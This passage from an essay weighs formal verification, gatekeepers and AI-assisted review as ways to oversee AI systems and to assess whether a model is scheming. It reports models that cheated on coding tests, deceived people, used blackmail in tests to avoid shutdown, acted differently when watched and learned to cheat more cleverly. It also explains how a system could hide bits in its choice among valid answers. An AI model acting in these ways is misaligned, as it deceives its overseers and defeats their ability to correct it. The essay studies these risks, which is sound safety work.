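They also disagreed about bridges. Omohundro pointed out that the world has five million of them, that engineers design them by explicit rules, and that they rarely fall. An AI system could supply a machine-checked proof that its design followed the rules. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still succeed. Omohundro accepts that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and concludes that people need better models. His own example, an attack on computer memory called Rowhammer, shows that these models would have to include the physics of the hardware. By reading certain memory cells over and over, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which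 a proof about the program's logic would miss.

Bounds have worked when a system's safety depends on a few quantities. Researchers used a model of aircraft motion to prove safety properties for part of ACAS X, which advises pilots on avoiding collisions. They assumed that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

Ammann thinks the same approach could eventually work for viruses. People would compare each protein that a virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect a human. This is much less work than Dickson assumed, though Ammann says it is still beyond present abilities and would rule out some helpful gene therapies. A test for cell entry would also miss another way of doing harm that Dickson mentions, which is to insert a sequence directly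 into a person's cells with gene-editing tools.

### Over-approximating people

Ammann aims her proposals at AI systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

The simplest model of a person allows them to do anything. Suppose an AI system advises a water plant operator who can open any valve. Under this model, the operator might open a dangerous combination of valves after reading any message, so the verifier cannot approve even a greeting. If engineers install an interlock that makes that combination physically impossible, every message becomes provably safe with respect to the valves, including a manipulative one. In both cases the result depends entirely on which valve combinations are physically possible, so the model of the operator contributes nothing.

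A more useful model would have to exclude some reactions. For instance, it might assume that a trained operator never breaks a written safety rule because of a message. Years of records could support this, but they would come from operators who had never dealt with a system that was good at persuasion, so the assumption is least reliable for the systems that people most want to contain.

Ammann accepts that her approach fits badly where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out the differences. Electricity demand is a good candidate for this exception, since a grid operator can forecast a city's use without knowing when any one person will boil a kettle. But such forecasts rely on people deciding more or less independently, and an AI system that could message every household at once could break that assumption.

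Her other defence is to limit how much the AI system can communicate. Suppose it draws up a train timetable, with a proof that the timetable meets every requirement and that no other timetable does. It can then choose only whether to hand over the answer, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 timetables qualified, its choice among them could convey 10 bits, and a thousand such choices could convey 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of hidden text. Ammann suggests capping the number of bits where a unique answer is impractical to require. But medical advice or an essay has no single correct wording, and she does not think the approach is promising for chatbots.

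### Goals that change

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes to allow. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values are not a fixed target. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and their views change. AI systems may cause some of the change. If years of talking to AI systems make people more willing to let these systems act alone, a specification written at the start would no longer match what people want, and it would be unclear whether to follow the specification or their new views.

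Ammann replies that a safety specification can be much more modest than a statement of human values. It can list states that a system must stay out of, such as a tank being above 50 degrees, and leave the rest open. Großmann agrees that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. One of his arguments even favours writing the target down. He wants people to judge a system against a target fixed beforehand, because if they decide what they intended only after seeing the outcome, they can call almost any harm misalignment.

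Some narrow targets still depend on facts that nobody knows. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how one protein binds to another. This may be harmless today, but if a new pathogen appeared that relied on a similar interaction, the same work could help someone make a weapon. A specification that guarded against every possible future pathogen would forbid much ordinary medicine.

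Dickson found the same problem in misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on who passes it on and to whom. The gatekeeper would need this information before releasing the answer.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that verification would fail even with a perfect model of the world and an agreed goal. They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question about what a program does has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which a computer can always count.

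No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will open a safe. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program never touches the safe, and we add a final instruction that opens it. The new program opens the safe exactly when the original stops, so a perfect detector of safe-opening programs would also tell us which programs stop.

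Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that reviews an AI assistant's programs. One of his programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. It passes a million-step test, but nobody can currently certify it.

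He shows that a record of a run can prove that a program opens the safe, but no finite run can prove that it never will. For a rule against leaking secrets, no procedure can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. He also shows how to defeat any given set of sound rules by writing a program that opens the safe if and only if the rules certify that it never will. Sound rules can never certify this program, so it never opens the safe, and the rules fail to certify a program that complies.

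A time limit helps in principle, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time runs out and see what it does. But a checker that is always right must spend about as long as the limit on some programs, so it cannot reliably be faster than running them in a sandbox.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure can be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast for every system, though any two are possible together. She notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For them she relies on results showing that even simple properties of neural networks can be extremely slow to verify in the worst case.

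She also argues that no finite set of observations can establish alignment. Her example is a system that answers 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold *θ*, and that counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those two values, so a checker that never tests an input in that range cannot tell them apart. This is a good argument against relying on tests but a poor one against proofs, because a checker that could read *θ* would only have to compare it with 0.05.

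Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the limit to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can tell, for every system certified as safe today, whether its next version will be safe too. A second AI system can't settle this, he argues, because anything able to audit a general system is itself a general system that needs an audit. A gatekeeper that checks proofs avoids this regress because it doesn't have to understand the system. It can require a proof for each new version and keep the old version running until it gets one, but the system then has to give up any change it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness.

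The most sweeping claim is in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which concludes that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but that they would need such a list to produce the examples that make the system safe. This assumes that the rules for staying safe are as hard to list as the rules for doing the job well, which is not true in chess. Nobody can write down how to play like a champion, but the rules for legal moves fit on a page, and a simple program can block any move that breaks them. Yao's argument is stronger in medicine or politics, where people cannot list the forbidden actions either.

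### What refusal costs

These theorems rule out a checker that accepts every safe program and no unsafe one. A gatekeeper doesn't have to be that good, because it can turn away whatever arrives without a proof. Pérez-Acle states the requirement exactly. If *P* is the set of safe programs, *O* the programs that the gatekeeper must let through and *A* the ones it does let through, it needs

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

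It may refuse any safe program outside *O*. The Linux operating system already works this way when people load small programs into its core through a facility called eBPF. The eBPF verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe.

Cruder checks reject more acceptable systems. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small model systems for which he could always work out the right answer. The simplest rule for the safe admits only systems that contain no instruction to open it. It let through 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For secrets, the simplest rule is to publish nothing, and the corresponding shares were 35.3% and 10.9%. Better methods correctly classified 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in his test language as safe or unsafe, and left the rest undecided. For secrets, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose status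 he could determine.

He also found that random programs rarely cause the trouble that the theorems describe. Among 2.2 million of them, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every one. He calls the obstacle "adversarial rather than typical". People worried about advanced AI do have an adversary in mind, but they lose little by rejecting programs that an adversary has made hard to check.

For some rules, refusal need not rule out any useful behaviour. Programmers can insert a check that halts a program just before it opens the safe. The altered program provably never opens the safe, and if the original would never have opened it, the check never fires and the two behave identically. This works because opening the safe is a specific instruction that a computer can recognise. Pérez-Acle points out that his forbidden operation is not a model of harm. Programmers can't insert a check that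 halts a chatbot just before it misleads a voter, because people can't say precisely enough what the check should look for. The obstacle here is Dickson's original complaint rather than Rice's theorem.

A gatekeeper will also reject good work when the AI system fails to find a proof that exists. On the 2025 vericoding benchmark, the best single model for each language failed about a third of the Dafny tasks and most of the Lean tasks, and a gatekeeper that required proofs would have rejected that work. These rejections should become rarer as AI systems get better at proving, and people can reduce them further by designing programs that are easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends.

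Better provers will not help where nobody can write the specification. Ammann expects her approach to work in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and research management, and she argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects people will still want unverified systems for some work. He also thinks it would be hard to limit AI to supplying verified tools, since anyone could ask a tool which action to take next and carry out the answers in a loop.

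## The objection that alignment research rests on judgement

As long as people use unverified AI systems, somebody has to decide whether each new one is safe to release. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this decision will depend on judgement however good provers become. Suppose an AI system could easily prove any provable statement. A laboratory could then be sure that its test software met its specification and that its statistics contained no mistakes. It would still have to decide whether a model that passed the tests would behave well once it had the power to do serious harm, and nobody knows how to write that question as a theorem.

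Bowkis and colleagues challenge a leading plan for aligning very capable AI. Under this plan, AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, each generation would help to assess the next, and people would hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperformed them. The plan could obviously fail if the agents were scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues set that case aside and argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce research that looks convincing, survives review and leads people to deploy a scheming model.

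### What the safety assessment has to judge

Alignment research is supposed to end in a calibrated overall safety assessment that shows a low risk. If assessors are calibrated, about one in a hundred of the models they give a 1% chance of scheming is scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days of weather, but nobody will have hundreds of powerful models whose real objectives are known.

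The assessment includes several fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues single out two. The first is judging how far results from a proxy apply to the real case. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive its users and build a detector that catches it 95% of the time. A computer can measure that rate, but whether the detector would also catch deception that arose by itself in a much more capable model depends on how closely the small model resembles the large one. To check this directly, researchers would need to know the large model's real objectives, which is what they built the detector to find out.

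The other task is to combine the evidence. An assessment may draw on many studies, each uncertain, and the uncertainties overlap because the studies share methods, models and reviewers. Assessors who misjudge the overlap can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if the studies contain no mistakes.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. They give no figures, but invented figures show how large the effect can be.

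Suppose assessors start with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is not scheming and 60% of the time if it is. All ten papers turn out to be reassuring. If the papers are independent, each one multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.6/0.9, and the odds after all ten are

1/4 × (0.6/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0043,

which is a probability of about 0.4%.

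Now suppose that all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave, and that this theory has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers' tests cannot detect scheming, so each paper is reassuring 90% of the time either way. The probability that a scheming model gets ten reassuring papers is then

0.7 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.109.

For a model that is not scheming, the probability is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. The odds of scheming are therefore 1/4 × 0.109/0.349 ≈ 0.078, or a probability of about 7%. A laboratory that accepted only risks below 1% would release the model based on the first calculation but not the second.

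| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 16% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 7.0% |

More papers of the same kind can never bring the chance of scheming below about 7%, because almost all the remaining risk lies in the case where the theory is wrong. The papers' agreement also does little to reveal an error in the theory, since a harmless model would usually produce reassuring results anyway. Ten such results raise the chance that the theory is wrong only from 30% to 35%. A study of the theory itself would help much more. If it cut the chance of error from 30% to 5%, the same ten papers would leave a 1.6% chance of scheming. It would also help if five of the papers relied on an unrelated theory with its own 30% chance of being wrong, which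 would leave a 3.7% chance of scheming.

A proof checker cannot help here, because every paper in the example is correct. The assessors have to notice that the papers share a theory and then estimate how likely that theory is to be wrong, and no procedure will give them the 30% figure.

Analysts made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. Their formulas for pricing mortgage securities were mathematically sound, but they estimated how often loans would default together using data from years when house prices had only risen.

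Some overlaps are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others are hard to find even if you look for them. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be interdependent even though no two of them are. For example, suppose you toss two coins and record whether they matched. You can't predict any one of these three results from just one of the others, but you can work it out from both. Overlaps can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

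Assessors could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer overlaps to work out, but they would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues see more promise in Bayesian networks, which some safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though people would still have to decide what those dependencies are.

One reader of the paper replied that people will know AI-written research contains errors and will give it less weight, so the main problem will be slow progress rather than false confidence. In the example, assessors who counted the ten papers as three independent ones would arrive at 6.9%, almost exactly the right answer. But if they applied the same discount to a hundred papers, they would count them as thirty and put the risk at about 1 in 770,000, although the right answer would still be 7%. So the discount has to grow with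 the volume of research, and AI agents will produce a lot of it.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to spot in research by AI agents.

Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose some work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removed everything the reviewers caught, 4 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones would remain. The work would be much better, but the same reviewers would now catch about a quarter of the errors, down from 78%. They would also have less reason to be suspicious, because the work would look nearly clean.

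Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", revealing its purpose to the model being tested. Taken alone, this is probably the weakest of the five reasons, because once people have seen such a mistake, a simple program can search for it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very faint clues, and a reviewer would not know which clues to look for.

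Copies of one model also share their weights, training and data, so they tend to share their errors. Human science corrects itself partly because rival groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A thousand copies of the same agent correct each other much less, even if they review one another's papers. The volume of their work makes this worse, because reviewers will be in a hurry and overlaps are harder to find in a larger body of evidence.

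Finally, the solution to alignment may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Free proofs would help most here, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem, but people could understand what that theorem stated. If an agent proved a model was safe using concepts no person understood, people could not tell whether its definition of "safe" matched theirs.

The evidence for all this is weaker than the argument. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, reports that every model it compares exaggerates claims and draws conclusions that don't match its methods. Bowkis and colleagues add examples of convincing but false mathematical proofs and cheating on coding tests. These examples show that agents make mistakes, but they are all mistakes that somebody caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present, but fear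 that this will change as the tasks get harder.

### Judgement inside crisp work

A laboratory might try to avoid the problem by giving agents only the crisp tasks and keeping the judgements for people. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, argues that nobody can separate the two neatly. In a comment on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he points out that an agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention.

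Suppose an agent tests a model in 1,000 conversations and finds that it lied in 20 of them. The agent plots the 2% next to the previous model's 5%, and the chart shows progress. But all 20 lies came from the 25 conversations in which the model had reason to think that nobody would read the transcript, so it lied in 80% of those. No test suite would catch this problem, because the code is correct and every number on the chart is accurate.

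Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that most of these judgements arguably don't matter much. He also expects that people will go on evaluating the important results for some time, which lets them correct errors that the agents share. He is probably right that most of the judgements are harmless, but it is hard to know which ones are not, and a person looking at the chart would have no sign that anything was missing. Once somebody thinks of separating observed from unobserved conversations, they can require every future report to do so, and a program can enforce the rule. Checks can therefore take over a judgement only after someone has recognised its importance.

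### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) explains why later work may not expose mistakes in alignment research as it does in most fields. Researchers usually have to trade direct feedback against safe feedback. A drug company can test a compound on cells in a dish, which is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. It could learn much more by giving the drug to everyone at once, but that might cause a catastrophe. There are steps in between, such as trying the drug on a few volunteers. If it harms them, the damage is limited and the company has learned something.

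Alignment research may have no mechanical check for the case that matters most. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, might be able to take control if it were misaligned, so researchers could not deploy it, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. They could instead reward agents for work that looks good to human evaluators, but that feedback is only as good as the evaluators.

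Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. Griffin describes a developer who trains an AI system to make money, first with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and then by running a company. The feedback becomes more direct and the losses larger, but the worst outcome is losing money or a court case. Even fuzzy tasks, such as judging research ideas or making company decisions, get some feedback, because good ideas eventually raise benchmark scores and good decisions eventually raise profits. Griffin claims only that this feedback is safe, not that automating capabilities research is. He worries that alignment could fall behind, and so fail even if a solution exists.

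In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes the same contrast. When a training run fails because a model exploited a flaw in its rewards, researchers can try again, but they may not get a second chance if the argument that a powerful system is safe turns out to be flawed. He is more hopeful than Griffin about much of the research, because a good deal of it consists of experiments on existing models, which scientists know how to evaluate. These experiments are also quick and often cheap, and researchers can look inside a model much more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out threat models and overall safety arguments, which relies almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

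Carlsmith also doubts that the impossibility of the experiment settles the matter. Before handing their friend Bob a butcher's knife, people can be confident that he won't stab them, because they know a lot about him. Similarly, evidence from safe situations might let researchers predict how an AI system would behave with a real chance to take control. This is a fair answer to the view that every prediction needs a direct test, but people's confidence in Bob also draws on long experience of what other people do with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems with a real chance to seize power. Carlsmith adds that a superintelligence may not have that chance from the start, in which case researchers could study the system itself while it was confined.

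### The reply from gradual progress

Many researchers expect AI systems to improve in steps small enough that errors will show up in weaker models first. Leike thinks the path to an automated alignment researcher "looks pretty continuous", so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go.

He has some evidence. Early in 2025 he was worried by models that cheated on coding tests, deceived people and, in tests, used blackmail to avoid being shut down. By the end of that year, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored much better on alignment audits. Fairly simple additions to the training data had cut this kind of harmful behaviour to almost nothing in Anthropic's models. The errors appeared while they were still easy to fix, in line with the reply's prediction.

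The reply assumes that a fault in a stronger model would have appeared in a weaker one in a form people could recognise. Bowkis and colleagues observe that misaligned models are often easy to catch today because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something blatantly deceptive, but a more capable model might do neither.

Developers also need models to behave in tests as they would elsewhere. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who was an early developer of Lean, argues that they are ceasing to do so, because models increasingly recognise when people are watching them and will seem aligned even when they are not. Leike's experience with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 suggests otherwise. His team removed a set of training data that had made the model more aware of being in a test, and the model became less aware and better behaved. He concluded that test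 awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, but he was writing in January 2026, and stronger models have since replaced the ones he discussed.

Even when developers find a fault, training against it may not remove it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method of training models on human feedback, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In that case, fixing errors on weaker models would hide the ones that remain.

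Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them. If each generation of agents has a 2% chance of approving a misaligned successor, the chance of at least one such approval in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Steps half as large would need twenty generations, so they would reduce the total risk only if they cut the risk at each step by more than half. They may well cut it that much, since a small step leaves less room for surprises, but nobody has measured how risk changes with step size.

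### The reply from measurable targets

Leike's other reply is that researchers have already made a good deal of alignment measurable, and agents can work on those parts without anyone having to judge each idea. One of his examples is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Its usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

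The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 81%, the method has recovered 0.7 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A program can compute this figure without judgement, but only for tasks whose correct answers are already known. The figure is useful for oversight only if a method that works on those tasks also works on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

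The same limit applies to work on known failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, argue that their agents' tasks are comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. The benchmark does determine whether a fix improves the score, but people still chose the benchmark and have to judge what a better score implies about a future model. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures as well, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

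Leike's preferred measure of overall alignment is an automated audit. One model places the model under test in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model rates the tested model's behaviour. He calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available. The audit is not a mechanical check, because a model does the rating.

He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although it spent much of the year on them. He doesn't think this is fatal, because developers only need an AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they could read and understand, and it could then align a superintelligence for them. This assumes that experts can recognise good alignment research when they read it. The low initial agreement among Baig and colleagues' safety researchers gives some reason to doubt that.

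Leike also suggests letting agents try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would weed out lucky results but would do much less to catch a mistaken theory, because copies of the same agent would probably bring the same theory to every replication.

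## The middle view that checking can be extended from easy cases

Leike accepts that much alignment research has no mechanical check, but he thinks people can still oversee it because judging work is usually easier than doing it. AI systems that became capable on checkable tasks could then help people judge the rest.

### Why judging should be easier than producing

Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* starts from an idea in computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but to check a finished grid you only have to look at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. Leike thinks the same holds far outside computing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can choose a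 smartphone without knowing how to build one. He grants some exceptions, since it is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is really yours.

He claims that alignment research follows the general pattern, and he gave this as a reason for optimism on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, when he was OpenAI's head of alignment. He argues that if judging an idea were as hard as having it, anyone who found a good idea would struggle to convince others, and the field would have to wait for every researcher to think of it independently. This is a good argument that experts can recognise some good ideas, but it gives little indication of how often they accept bad ones, which can spread through a field in the same way.

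Leike also expects AI assistants to make judging easier. For example, a program might have 50,000 lines, one of which would let an attacker in. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 100 hours to read it all. If an assistant lists ten suspicious lines and each takes half an hour to test, the reviewer can test them all in five hours. The reviewer will find the bad line if it is on the list, but otherwise will learn only that those ten lines are harmless.

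Leike divides tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks reliably by themselves. They can judge level-two tasks with the help of an assistant they trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. Level-two alignment research would have no flaws that people could confirm once somebody pointed them out. Leike thinks this level alone would get people very far. He is less sure about higher levels, and he doubts that anyone has a good system for judging economic policy.

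It is hard to know which level a task is on, and an AI system might be better at this than its trainers. It could then recognise a level-four task in a training process that can only judge level three, and act on that task without effective oversight.

### What the experiments found

To test whether assistants help judges, researchers need hard tasks for which they know the answers. Leike suggests taking an AI system's answer to a real question and adding a flaw to it. Researchers then show each judge either the original or the altered version, at random, and see whether an assistant makes judges better at finding the flaw. But an assistant might learn to recognise signs of tampering, which wouldn't help it find flaws that arise naturally.

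In an early study of this kind, people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. Leike's later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two more experiments from his time at OpenAI. His team trained a model to point out bugs that people had inserted into code, and it missed far fewer of them than ChatGPT did. The team then asked people to judge whether programs were correct without running them. People who had the model's help did better on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

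The other experiment used school-level maths problems to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. It trained one model to write correct solutions that a small model would accept, another to write wrong solutions that the small model would accept, and the small model to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had taken no part in it and had 45 seconds to judge each solution became faster and more accurate. People became worse at judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. However, the model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it could have.

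These results are encouraging for easy maths and inconclusive for code, and the models involved are now well out of date. Leike expected a stronger critic to show a clearer effect. The experiment in which people judged real programs resembles oversight most closely, so it would be the most useful to repeat.

### Verifier's law

If assistants are going to help, somebody has to train them, and under verifier's law this is easier for tasks whose results are easier to check. Wei lists five conditions that a task should meet:

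1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked from better to worse.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can quickly measure the outer hexagon and confirm that the inner ones don't overlap, and it can do this for thousands of arrangements at once. Everyone agrees that a smaller outer hexagon is better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has made progress on this kind of problem. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

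A safety assessment does badly on every condition. Experts disagree about what a good one looks like, reading one properly takes days, and few people are qualified to do it. The verdict depends partly on the reviewer, and nobody has a scale for ranking assessments.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI systems have solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of these meet the first four conditions. But he also notes that it is hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting them. The popular benchmarks therefore include very few hard-to-check tasks and can't show that AI systems improve more slowly on such tasks. The law is still plausible, because training needs some signal about which attempts were better.

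AlphaEvolve's success also comes from not needing to generalise. Wei points out that a system working on an unsolved problem can concentrate entirely on that problem, and it doesn't matter whether what it learns applies to anything else. Oversight does need to generalise, because overseers can score a model's behaviour in some situations and want to know how it will behave in others.

Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at the tasks that people can verify, and doesn't claim that skill will spread to the rest. Companies may still train AI on the other tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* traces much of today's misbehaviour to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. If that is right, a bad check does more harm than slowing the training down, because the model learns whatever the check rewards.

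### Leike's plan for the tasks without a check

Leike wants to use AI to do alignment research, which he accepts is a hard task with few known right answers. In the approach he described in a 2024 talk, a model first learns from examples of human research. People then grade the model's own research, which should take it beyond those examples if grading research is easier than doing it. After that, AI assistants help the graders, and researchers try to get the model to generalise beyond what the graders can judge. People would need to trust the model only for this job.

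*Alignment is not solved* offers a guess at why its author's team made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Careful reasoning may not help much on the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers. If so, the team's experiments may provide little evidence about fuzzy tasks where reasoning does help, such as alignment research. The paper proposes to write a rubric for good work, train on it, and keep refining it until agents can no longer satisfy it without producing something interesting.

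In an April post, Leike (2026) says that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. His team therefore pointed its automated researchers at scalable oversight, where it can measure progress. A better oversight method would then let agents work on fuzzier problems that people can supervise only weakly. The plan cleverly uses a problem with a score to make progress on problems without one. It depends on high-scoring methods still working when there is no score, and the evidence on that kind of transfer is mixed.

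Leike's fallback is that agents who never acquire good taste could still do the engineering, and taste takes up only a very small part of his team's time. If that share were 5% and agents did everything else instantly, the team could do 20 times as much research. But its members would then spend all their time on judgements of taste, and would have to make 20 times as many. Those judgements can decide whether the research is any good, even if they take up little of the team's time now.

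### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith gives a fuller account of how checking might spread. Suppose some professors write a textbook on string theory and you want to know whether it is accurate. You could check its claims, or you could look at who the professors are and how they wrote it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and people rely on evidence about the process more than they notice. Reviewers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do good research, but less reason to believe this about an AI system, so they have to examine the AI's work more closely.

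Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question about generalisation. Researchers study how an AI system behaves on work they can check, and look inside the system if they can, to predict how it will behave on work they can't check. For example, they might train a system to imitate Bob, a first-rate alignment researcher. If it kept producing work like Bob's on tasks it had never seen, they might come to trust it on tasks that nobody could check. Carlsmith leaves open whether this would work and whether Bob has written enough to train on.

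Judging outputs has limits, even with help. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely the work was divided. But his goal is to judge research at the level of the best human experts, and those experts could do much of the judging.

He also sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
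|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear measurement improves or doesn't | Predicting internet text, reducing a model's rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics, with some interpretation | Biology, physics, much alignment research |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism, overall safety strategies |

Agents can already do some alignment work of the "number go up" kind. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to find ways to reduce known failures such as deception, and the agents' best methods beat the ones the researchers found.

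Carlsmith is optimistic about experimental work because people have a good record of judging normal science. He thinks the record is weaker where experiments or formal methods are missing. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle disputes about theories that make no testable predictions. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, and disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because it made predictions that people could test.

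His plan is to automate the testable research first. Huge numbers of AI researchers could then run experiments on ways of judging work, such as AI assistance for reviewers and tools for looking inside models, and use the best methods on conceptual research. The methods would be hard to test on philosophy, where there is no agreed set of right answers, so the researchers would partly have to hope that methods that work elsewhere also work there.

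How serious this is depends on how much conceptual research people need, and when. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first AI that does research as well as the best humans without major advances that nobody can test. Somebody would still have to combine the evidence into an argument that this AI was safe, but people might be able to do most of that themselves. But he expects untestable conceptual work to matter between that point and superintelligence.

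He finds some comfort in commercial incentives. Companies want AI systems that can design drugs and plan business strategies, and they can't train those systems well without learning to judge such work. Some of what they learn should help with alignment research. But it may come too late if AI speeds up AI research first. Mistakes in a business plan also usually do less harm than mistakes in alignment research.

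Scheming would weaken much of this. A scheming system could behave well wherever researchers could check it, so its behavior there would be unreliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. People would then have to rely on checking its work, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting useful experiments than useful conceptual research from a system that may be scheming.

In his 2024 talk, Leike makes the bolder claim that being able to draw out a model's full abilities would go a long way towards preventing deception. He argues that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches, and using all its ability, would catch the agent misbehaving. This assumes that detecting sabotage is easier than committing it.

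### Wentworth's objection

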